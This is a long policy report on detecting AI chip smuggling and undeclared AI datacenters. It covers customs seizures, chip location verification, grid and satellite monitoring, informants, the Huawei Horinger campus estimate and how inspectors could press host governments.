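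The datacenter has links to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who the company says left in August 2025. These links merit investigation but don't prove that Megaspeed diverted this machine or any other. Reuters also reviewed shipping records showing that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. If some of it arrived after June 2025, Nvidia's own ban didn't stop every supplier, since server makers such as Gigabyte also sell Nvidia's chips.

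Investigators can also look for evidence in finished AI models. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. But a Chinese developer could have rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which was generally legal until November 2026, so the fingerprints might not come from smuggled chips.

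### What prosecutors and customs officers have established

Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to the joint statement. Most of that value comes from one case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company that was redirecting them to China. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

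Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in the case of Hao Global, a Texas company, and says a plea deal supports the belief that they reached China. This evidence is better than a newspaper's count of missing chips, which is 28 times as large, because it comes from a defendant's admission.

Police in Singapore arrested three men in February 2025 over the sale of servers with Nvidia chips that later went to Malaysia. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, treats the case as showing that Chinese companies had built a "black compute network" outside China. The arrests alone don't establish that, because even if the men lied about who would get the servers, prosecutors would need other evidence to show who ended up using them.

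On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport stopped a shipment from another Asian country of 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million). According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the shipping papers described the servers as electric components, and there was no permit to send them on. Officials suspect that the same syndicate was behind five attempts, including one in June. Officers seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit in the June case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

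Malaysia has not said which country the October servers came from or where they were going, beyond "another Asian country". That country may well be China, but customs officers have not confirmed it.

| Case | What investigators have or allege | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers sent to a pass-through company | Charged, not proved |
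| Singapore, February 2025 | Illegal sale of servers that went on to Malaysia | Arrests |
| Malaysia, October 2026 | 30 servers with a false description and no permit | Seized; syndicate and destination under investigation |
| Shanghai system | 72 Blackwell chips sold to a customer in Malaysia | Serial numbers match; route unknown |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for | Suspected; blacklisted for risk; no charges reported |

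Epoch AI added up all the public allegations of chip smuggling to China from 2024 and 2025 and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that, so a single acquittal could change the total greatly. Epoch AI then adjusted for allegations that might be false and for undetected smuggling, and made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. Combining the two estimates gives about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power.

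The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is about 25%. Even the bottom of the range would fill 14 example sites.

### The chance of stopping a large order

Suppose the example site's owner smuggles in its 20,000 chips in servers of eight, and each shipment is as large as the one Malaysia seized in October:

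20,000 ÷ 8 = 2,500 servers

2,500 ÷ 30 ≈ 83 shipments

Suppose also that customs officers have a 5% chance of stopping each shipment, and that the outcome of one has no effect on the others. The chance that they stop none of them is:

0.95^83 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%

The officers would almost certainly catch at least one shipment. But on average they would stop only about four shipments, or 125 servers, and the other 95% of the servers would arrive. Replacing the lost servers at $407,000 each would cost the owner about $51 million, which wouldn't stop a project that costs over a billion dollars.

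Customs officers don't need to stop most shipments if the first seizure leads investigators to the whole operation. If each shipment has a 5% chance of being caught, an average of 19 get through before the first seizure. Those contain 570 servers, or 23% of the order. If officers could then close the route and find the remaining servers, the owner would have fewer than 5,000 chips. Epoch AI argues that detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals.

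Larger shipments would improve the smuggler's chances if each carried the same risk as a smaller one. With 72 servers in each, as in the June seizure, the owner needs only 35 shipments, and the chance of losing none rises to 17%. With 500 in each, the owner needs five shipments and the chance is 77%. But 500 servers, worth $200 million, are harder to pass off as electric components, and losing one shipment would cost the owner a fifth of the order. If a shipment's risk grows in proportion to the number of servers in it, the smuggler gains almost nothing by using larger ones.

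Official protection matters much more. If a minister's office tells customs to leave these shipments alone, and the chance of stopping each one drops to 0.5%, the chance that all 83 get through is 66%. Protection also breaks the assumption that the shipments are independent. Imagine an even chance that the owner has bought protection, in which case officers stop nothing, and an even chance that the owner hasn't, in which case they stop 10% of shipments. The average is still 5%, but now:

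0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9^83 ≈ 0.50

The chance that nobody catches anything has risen from 1.4% to 50%, with no change in the average. A customs service that reports a respectable seizure rate may therefore still let one favoured customer through every time. A host state that wants the site will almost never intercept the chips at its own border, so other governments have to stop them before they get there.

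The 5% is an assumption, and Malaysia's five known attempts can't confirm it, because nobody has published the number that succeeded.

### Joining up the evidence

Customs officers, manufacturers and prosecutors each have access to only part of the evidence in a smuggling case. A customs officer who opens a crate in Kuala Lumpur can see that the declaration is false and read the machine's serial number. The manufacturer can look up who bought the machine, what else that customer ordered and whether anyone has asked for repairs. Prosecutors can get bank records and messages, with a court's permission where the law requires it.

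If the system works, the officer sends the serial numbers to the manufacturer within a day or two. The manufacturer finds, say, that the 30 servers belonged to an order of 600, stops further deliveries and tells the authorities where the other 570 were supposed to go. Officers visit that address. If the servers aren't there, investigators in the buyer's country ask who paid for them, and customs services along the route look for the same freight company. Everyone involved should keep the original records and note who has handled the machines, so that a court can rely on the evidence.

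In practice this takes longer. Police officers can often exchange tips informally, but a foreign court may need a formal request for legal assistance, which can take months. Manufacturers worry about disclosing customer lists, and investigators worry that someone at the manufacturer will warn the buyer. Three days after Bloomberg's report on the Shanghai system, Gigabyte said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it. That was a short time and included a weekend, but the machine had left Gigabyte about a year earlier, and it was journalists who found the serial numbers.

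The joint visit to Megaspeed is a better example, because Singapore's officers had powers there and the Americans had two decades of experience with export cases. Malaysia is also working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling, according to Teoh. In a July fact sheet, C4ADS (2026) called for BIS and South-East Asian governments to coordinate in this way, and for chipmakers to verify that their products reach only authorised buyers.

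A shared register would save some of the work. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed one that would record who has each chip. Inspectors could then choose chips at random and ask to see them. Suppose the press reports about Megaspeed are right, and 50,000 of its 136,000 GPUs were missing. An inspector who asked for just ten, chosen at random from the full list, would have found all of them with a probability of only:

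(86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10 ≈ 0.01, or 1%

Small samples are good at exposing a large diversion but much worse at finding a small one. If only 1% of the chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten would find all ten 90% of the time. The inspector also has to choose the chips, because an owner would choose ones that are still there.

BIS has few people abroad to make these visits. In 2023 it carried out roughly 1,500 checks on buyers worldwide, covering everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. A single officer covered South-East Asia and Australia in 2024. At one visit a week, and with no other work, that officer would have needed more than two years to visit Malaysia's 117 approved datacenter projects. IAPS therefore also wanted a larger budget for BIS. The joint statement says monetary penalties for export violations are 18 times what they were under the Biden administration. Higher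 penalties are welcome, but a fine usually comes years after the chips have gone.

### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification would let officials check many chips without visiting them. A trusted server sends a chip a random number that nobody has used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The server uses a matching public key, which the manufacturer recorded at the factory, to confirm that the reply came from the right chip. It also measures how long the reply took.

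A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 12 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most six of them travelling in each direction:

(12 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,200 km

The chip must be within 1,200 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables bend, network equipment causes delays and signing the number takes time. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, this rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,700 km away. A chip there would need at least 37 milliseconds to reply through fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a very cautious checker would use a limit of 1,800 km, which still rules out Shanghai.

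A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or a congested network. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds puts the chip somewhere within 4,000 km, a circle that includes Shanghai, but the chip could also be across the street. The server should therefore send many requests and use the fastest reply. Several servers in different cities can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles.

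Even then, the location estimate may be too rough for a customs case. The 1,200 km circle around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore, Phnom Penh and Ho Chi Minh City, so a chip could leave Malaysia without a permit and still pass. The test also doesn't reveal who owns the chip, who is renting it or what it is running. Location verification doesn't address illicit remote access, because a chip in a Malaysian datacenter gives the same reply whether its user is in Penang or Beijing.

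The test locates a chip's secret key, which may not be where the chip is. If somebody copied the key onto an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer could answer for a chip in Shanghai and pass every check. Manufacturers should therefore keep the key in a part of the chip that can sign messages but never reveals the key, and give every chip a different key, so that one theft exposes only one chip. They also need to protect their factory records and the software that runs the checks. Relaying the message to a distant chip without stealing its key doesn't help a smuggler, because the extra distance adds delay.

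The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to put the requirement in place, and sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it shouldn't be or been tampered with. It is still a bill, with the same January deadline as the Remote Access Security Act.

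In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that datacenter owners could choose to install. It reports on the condition of their chips and can estimate where they are. Nvidia now reportedly requires cloud companies outside the United States to run this software, called Fleet Intelligence. If so, Nvidia has moved faster than legislation, and its requirement covers the companies that most worry US officials. But a contract binds only the customers who sign it, so it wouldn't automatically cover universities, resellers or the owners of chips that Nvidia sold years ago. Nvidia could also drop the requirement at any time.

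It also leaves Nvidia checking on its own customers. Nvidia loses a sale each time it finds a problem, so it has some reason not to look hard. It did stop selling to Megaspeed in 2025, but only after investigators had asked for its records. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reported that Democrats in Congress were examining whether the company's contacts with Commerce officials had influenced the investigation, though this has not been established. Sending the location reports to BIS as well as to Nvidia would make any such influence matter less.

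Foreign buyers worry that the American government will use location-checking software to spy on them or switch off their machines. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over supposed back doors in the H20, and pointed to American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and argued that a hidden off switch would help hackers. Checking a chip's location doesn't require an off switch or access to the customer's data. Publishing the software's code would let buyers confirm this, although some would probably still prefer Huawei's chips.

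The owner of an illicit datacenter would not reply. Chips also stop replying when they break, sit in warehouses or go offline for repairs, so silence is ambiguous. If 1% of the example site's chips were offline at any time, 200 would be silent on an ordinary day, scattered among different servers. If 240 chips in 30 neighbouring servers all stopped replying within an hour and stayed silent for a month, the manufacturer would have good reason to ask for an explanation, and BIS to ask for a visit. By then the servers might be in another country, and their last reply would not help to find the building they had been moved to.

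## Finding a datacenter that nobody has declared

Once smuggled chips have stopped responding, somebody has to find the building they are in. A cooperative host government could probably do it within days by asking its electricity company about large new customers. A foreign government that can't rely on the host has to use trade records, photographs and whatever people who have been inside the building will tell it.

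Finding undeclared datacenters may be the weakest part of controlling AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare it with watching known sites and controlling new chips, and expect it to fail first as it takes less computing power to do something dangerous. They relied on open research, though, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Counting the chips

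A sensible first step for an analyst is to add up the chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract those that known owners have. The difference gives some idea of how much there is to look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would get several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

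Koopmanschap and Barten made a rough version of this count from public data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining chips to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these chips with more work, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden datacenter could therefore have roughly a million chips at most.

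A ceiling of a million H100s is high, since that many would fill 50 sites like the example. The example site would hold only 0.1% of the world's chips, so an audit that lost track of one chip in a thousand could miss it. Chips that have burned out, gone into storage or changed hands without paperwork leave the same gap in the accounts as chips in a secret datacenter. The accounts also don't show where a datacenter is, though they may narrow the search to a country or a port.

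### Orders for cooling and electrical equipment

The owner of the example site also needs transformers, switchgear, probably backup generators, and enough cooling to remove about 30 MW of heat. Large transformers can take years to arrive, so an order may give warning long before the site runs.

An order is most suspicious when the equipment doesn't suit the buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but produce enough heat to justify cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so it is unusual for a company with a small warehouse to order one. An order for liquid cooling, which some of the newest AI chips need, is a better clue because few other businesses buy it.

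The order could still be quite small. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google datacenter in Omaha whose seven cooling towers have a total capacity of 210 MW, or 30 MW each. One tower that size, plus a spare, could cool the example site. Many companies make this equipment, and a host government could order it in the name of a hospital or a power station. The buyer may also be building an ordinary datacenter. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI cited a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of datacenter electricity went to uses other than AI. That share has surely fallen since, but there are still many ordinary datacenters.

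### Electricity use

An AI datacenter that trains models uses nearly as much power at 3 a.m. as at noon, while most businesses close for the night and use less. Engineers measure how steady a customer's demand is with the load factor, its average demand divided by its peak. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) examined a sample of 796 buildings that each averaged more than 50 kilowatts and found only six with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

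By Parshall's estimate, 20,000 H100s would draw an average of 32 MW with cooling, as much as 26,000 American homes use. A utility would almost certainly notice a new customer of that size. The owner could instead put the chips behind the meter of a factory that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that somebody would notice if the chips used more than a fifth of the factory's electricity. On that assumption, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide 20,000 H100s. All of them are facilities such as refineries, steel mills and chip factories, which officials already document heavily.

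Utilities have found loads much smaller than a datacenter's. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they did this at some 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and looked for thieves where the two didn't match. It cut the theft by more than 80%. Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to catch 5,133 electricity thefts between 2021 and 2025.

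But these utilities were losing money and wanted to catch the thieves. Parshall's results apply to a country monitoring its own grid, whose measurements it can trust. A host state that wants the datacenter can tell its utility to keep quiet, so foreign analysts would have to look for new power lines, a larger power station or unexplained fuel deliveries. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner could fairly easily avoid grid monitoring by generating power on site. Diesel generators at the example site would be conspicuous because of the daily tanker trucks, but a gas pipeline or a small hydroelectric dam would attract less attention.

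Many innocent customers also use power day and night, including smelters, paper mills and cold stores. Bitcoin mines are an especially close match because they are also buildings full of chips that give off heat. American officials have identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW, about twice what the example site needs.

### Satellite and infrared images

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI datacenter from a warehouse or factory by looking for a combination of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse can have the same large flat roof, but it usually has trucks and loading bays around its edges. Local designs vary, and in China and the Gulf the substation is often indoors.

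How much an analyst can recognise depends on the size of the site. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, which put each chip at about one kilowatt.

| Number of H100s | Power | What shows from above | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | Bitcoin mines, ordinary datacenters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
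| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost any business |

In a test by Joshua Clymer, an image classifier recognised every datacenter above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a tiny sample, but the result agrees with the cooling evidence. The example site would need 26 MW with H100s, which puts it above the limit, but Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled GB200 chips could provide the same computing power with about 13 MW.

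Recognising a datacenter in a photograph is much easier than finding one somewhere in a country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* considers satellite images good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown sites. In April 2025 the builder of a datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but a photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The analysts could spot the discrepancy because they already knew where the site was. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing power (90% range 30 to 79%), even though most owners aren't hiding their datacenters. It would probably cover a smaller share of sites as small as the example.

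Some datacenters show few outward signs of what they are, even when nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of its AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that putting the chips under the sea is a less likely way to evade a treaty than burying them or disguising the building as ordinary industry.

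Infrared images can help show which parts of a site are running. SatVu, a company that sells them, published one of a large American site in which warm chillers and transformers showed which parts were active. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* identifies the site as a bitcoin mine. The heat showed that its machines were working, but an AI datacenter would have looked much the same.

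### Informants

Someone who has been inside a datacenter can report what no camera can, such as what kind of chips it has, who pays for them and who gives the orders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for a treaty, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

This method doesn't have a minimum size in megawatts, but it works better when more people know the secret. Parshall estimates that a technician has to work on every 16 chips about once a year. For the example site that is 1,250 repairs a year, or more than three a day, so it needs a permanent staff as well as electricians and guards. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of telling a foreign government in any year, and they decide independently. With 100 people, the chance that at least one of them talks is:

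1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

With 20 people the chance is 18%, and with 500 it is over 99%. A host state could greatly reduce these chances by using soldiers, housing them on site and threatening their families.

Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and inspectors confirmed its existence. But at about the same time, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball was describing mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the American government used his story to argue for war. A technician at an AI datacenter might tell the truth about the racks of chips without knowing whether the customers were breaking any law.

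### Huawei's Horinger campus

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in November 2026, shows how much an analyst can learn from satellite images once they know where a datacenter is. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution images of the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI datacenters. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips because it had far fewer cooling towers than the other two. That left four buildings that looked complete and had a lot of cooling equipment.

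Analysts identified the type of each cooling unit, measured it and counted the units. Epoch AI's model, built from the specifications of hundreds of products, uses these measurements to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. The result was up to 286 MW of power for computing hardware, or about 72 MW per building. The example site would take up little more than a third of one building.

Epoch AI then looked for signs of which buildings were running. Some cooling fans had coloured "ghosts" in the images because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades were moving. One image seemed to show water vapour above a tower, and another showed parked cars. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of the first building to June 2025 and the third to August 2026. A local government notice said that the fourth had completed an acceptance filing in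 September, and Epoch AI expects it to be running by late December.

Cooling capacity is a limit, and the owner may not have filled every rack. Local reports put rack occupancy in the area at about 76%, so for all four buildings:

286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

The three buildings already running account for about 170 MW of this. To get from power to chips, Cottier and Bye looked at which chips Huawei had been selling four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100 (the match with the occupancy rate is a coincidence):

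105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The older chips bring the total to about 81,000, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the cooling. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, but misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error. When it mistook the condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model produced an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Computing power also depends on which chips the site uses. If the three Horinger buildings held H100s, at 1.3 kilowatts each, 170 megawatts would run about 130,000 of them. A site full of smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore have 60% more computing power than estimated and look the same from above.

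Huawei did not hide the campus. Construction began after an official ceremony, the government published notices about the buildings, and Huawei's documents described the servers. Without these sources, the analysts would have had to guess the occupancy rate and the type of chip, and they might not have known where to point the satellite. Horinger is good evidence that outsiders can estimate the size of a large known site, but much weaker evidence that they could find a secret one.

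### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an analyst has 500 candidate sites, roughly the number of datacenters above 10 MW in a 2023 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. One of them is illicit. A test catches an illicit site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. On average it will flag about 25 of the 499 honest sites, so the chance that any given alarm is true is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%

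When a test that sounds very accurate raises an alarm, it is wrong more than 96% of the time because legitimate sites far outnumber illicit ones. Adding tests of the same quality helps a great deal if their errors are independent and the analyst acts only on sites that every test flags.

| Number of tests | Honest sites flagged by all of them | Chance that an alarm is true | Chance of catching the illicit site |
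|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25 | 3.5% | 90% |
| Two | 1.2 | 39% | 81% |
| Three | 0.06 | 92% | 73% |

Requiring more tests also means missing the illicit site more often. An alarm with a 39% chance of being true would easily justify buying more images or asking the host for an explanation, but it would be a poor reason to impose sanctions.

Real tests are rarely independent. A bitcoin mine has large cooling units, uses power all night and glows in infrared, so it will probably fail all three tests for the same reason. Suppose that 60% of the 25 honest sites flagged by the first test also fail the second, instead of 5%. Fifteen honest sites remain, and the chance that an alarm is true becomes:

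0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 15) ≈ 0.05, or 5%

In that case, the second test barely improves on the 3.5% from the first. Analysts get better results by combining types of evidence that are wrong for different reasons. For example, Bitcoin miners don't usually buy AI chips, so analysts could use import records to rule out most of the sites that an infrared camera flags.

Different methods can also miss the same datacenter, since burying it hides it from both ordinary and infrared cameras. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares its methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers the holes in the one before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly describes its six layers as "largely independent". It is reasonable to hope for such independence when a company is hiding from its own government. But a host state that protects a site can falsify the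 customs records, silence the utility and watch the workers' phones, causing several methods to miss the site at once.

Analysts also have to check that two pieces of evidence don't come from the same source. A newspaper might report a rumour about a secret site, an informant might repeat it, and an analyst might then look at a blurry building with the rumour in mind. At Horinger, the estimate of the number of chips depends partly on the power estimate, so analysts can't use it to confirm the power estimate.

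Even a correct identification may show only that an AI datacenter exists. Parshall reports that the pattern of a site's power use can help distinguish training a model from running a finished one, but this requires fast measurements on the local grid. Investigators will usually need documents, a witness or an inspection to show that the site is illicit.

### Small and scattered sites

These problems are the main reason Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips than search for buildings. Every AI chip is relevant to an AI treaty, while most large buildings with heavy cooling are not. Searching for datacenters would also lead inspectors to places such as classified government computer centres, which no state wants foreigners to visit. Fewer than 20 factories would need monitoring for advanced chips, compared with hundreds or thousands of datacenters. Once a chip has a known owner and serial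 number, location verification can help track it.

Searching for buildings is even harder when the sites are small. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 MW, and they think a state could probably hide a site of that size. The owner of the example site could get below the 10 MW satellite limit by dividing it into four. Several sites can train one model by each working on its own copy and exchanging updates occasionally instead of after each step. Scher and Thiergart think a state that wanted to break a treaty would willingly accept a 30% higher cost to train this way. Parshall's simulations suggest that the extra computing is often trivial, unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. Nobody knows exactly how much extra computing the largest models would need.

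Chip tracking is also harder when a cluster is small. Somebody who needs only 16 chips can buy them through a company that does nothing else suspicious and carry them in two servers in the back of a van. Chips sold before tracking began are an even bigger problem. If a treaty's first census missed 1% of the world's 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for ten example sites or more than 12,000 clusters of 16.

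MIRI's draft treaty originally required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, but someone could avoid this by linking many clusters just under the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit, requiring owners to also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because each cluster has to hold a whole copy of the model. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many clusters.

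By Parshall's figures, this depends heavily on the size of the model. Training with 10^26 operations over two years would take about 130 clusters of 16 H100s if memory were unlimited, and about 300 within MIRI's limit. Training with 10^27 operations would take about 1,300 clusters with unlimited memory and almost 34,000 within the limit. Each cluster would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, and Parshall counts roughly 235,000 American businesses and factories that could hide one behind their own meters.

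Scattering the chips has a drawback for the owner, because finding one cluster may expose the rest. Parshall calculates that fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of 130 clusters within two years. That is about a tenth of the number of workplace inspections the American safety regulator already carries out. A project of 10^25 operations needs only 13 clusters, so the same chance of finding one would require over 20,000 visits a year.

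Besides inspections and the initial census, MIRI relies heavily on whistleblowers. Its treaty would protect and reward researchers who report secret projects, and MIRI argues that no one could guarantee that all the technicians needed to maintain tens of thousands of clusters would stay quiet. This argument is convincing for a huge project in a country where people can safely talk to a journalist or an inspector, but less so for the example site divided into four, where a few dozen soldiers could do the repairs and might believe they were serving their country.

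## Inspecting a suspected site and pressing the host government

An analyst who has found a likely illicit datacenter still can't prove what is inside, and only the host government can lawfully send someone in to look. That government may be unaware of the site or protecting it, and other governments can learn which from how it answers their questions.

### From a quiet question to a public accusation

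Suppose American analysts think the example site is in an industrial district of a third country. Two independent tests flagged the building, so by the last section's arithmetic there is a 39% chance that it is illicit. One of the building's technicians is also talking to the analysts.

The analysts first need a way to share what they know without exposing the technician. They can pass on a conclusion instead of the original report, and look for other evidence of the same fact. If the technician mentions a row of cooling towers behind a wall, the analysts can buy a commercial satellite photograph of the towers and show the host that. They should leave out anything that only a few people know. If only four technicians have ever entered the second hall, asking about it would let the host narrow its search for the source to those four.

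States that share intelligence about a suspected site also lose the advantage of surprise. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed that it was a secret site at Fordow, which their intelligence services had been watching. Iran had probably realised that they knew. A complicit host could likewise announce that a hidden datacenter was a new university computing centre. The announcement would still help investigators somewhat, because a declared datacenter is easier to ask about. In Iran's case, inspectors visited Fordow within weeks.

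Next, an ambassador can privately ask the host government a narrow question, such as which company uses the new 36 MW power connection. An honest official can answer from the electricity company's records, and a false answer is fairly easy to check. Asking privately also lets the government correct a mistake without humiliating itself.

If the host government gives a poor answer, the ambassador can suggest a way for it to cooperate without embarrassment. The ambassador might suggest that the company deceived the licensing office, or that the building needs a fire inspection, which would give local officers a reason to enter. Foreign governments can also offer engineers or money. In the late 1990s the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of talks and American promises of more than 500,000 tons of food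 aid, North Korea let an American team in. In May 1999 the team found empty tunnels that were unsuitable for a reactor. The visit settled the question without a confrontation, but rewarding access with aid may encourage other governments to invite suspicion.

A formal request for access puts more pressure on the host, but a refusal can be hard to interpret. Suppose a host would refuse 80% of the time if the site was illicit, and 20% of the time if it was honest. After a refusal, the chance that the site is illicit rises from 39% to:

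(0.39 × 0.8) ÷ (0.39 × 0.8 + 0.61 × 0.2) ≈ 0.72, or 72%

If the building is on a military base, an honest host might refuse 70% of the time. The same calculation then gives only 42%, so the refusal is hardly evidence.

Publicity usually comes last, because a host that has publicly denied an accusation will find it hard to back down, and publicity may prompt the operator to start moving the chips. But other countries won't join the pressure unless they can see some evidence. In an emergency, such as when attacks on hospitals are coming from the site, the foreign minister should telephone the host at once and ask it to cut the power.

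| Step | Cooperative host | Negligent host | Complicit host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing intelligence | Keeps it secret and starts its own check | Loses it in a ministry, or lets it leak | Warns the operator |
| Private question | Names the owner within days | Doesn't know, and takes weeks to ask | Denies everything, or asks who talked |
| Excuse or offer of help | Uses it if it needs to | Accepts the engineers | Takes the money but keeps the engineers out |
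| Request for access | Sends its own officers, perhaps with foreign observers | Agrees after a delay | Offers a tour of one room next month |
| Publicity | Publishes what its officers found | Acts out of embarrassment | Calls it slander and shows journalists a tidied hall |

A slow reply doesn't prove guilt, because busy and badly run ministries are slow about everything.

### What inspectors could establish on site

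Counting chips is the easiest job. If four inspectors each read one server's label a minute, they need about ten and a half hours for the example site's 2,500 servers. Software can list the chips' serial numbers much faster, but the operator may have altered it, so the inspectors should also open some of the servers. If the operator had swapped the chips in 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one altered server with a probability of:

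1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95, or 95%

The manufacturer's records show who bought each machine, but contracts, bank payments and the list of people with administrator passwords are better evidence of who controls the site now. One company can own the building while another owns the servers and a third decides what runs on them, so inspectors need all three kinds of record.

Electricity bills limit what the operator can plausibly claim. If the operator says half the chips have been idle since March, but the hardware has drawn 26 MW all summer, someone has been using them. At full power, the site could have performed about 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If the customers' declared jobs add up to only 2 × 10^25, the inspectors should ask about the rest. Badly written software can make chips draw a lot of power while doing little computation, so the difference doesn't prove there was a secret training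 run.

Records of use could explain the difference. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical American-Chinese agreement under which operators of large clusters must keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. An operator could publish a short mathematical fingerprint of each day's log, which would no longer match if anybody later changed the log. The fingerprint would not reveal an entry that was false when it was written. Specialised hardware could make such entries harder to fake by certifying what the chips did. The example site would have no such records unless its owner or the host had required them.

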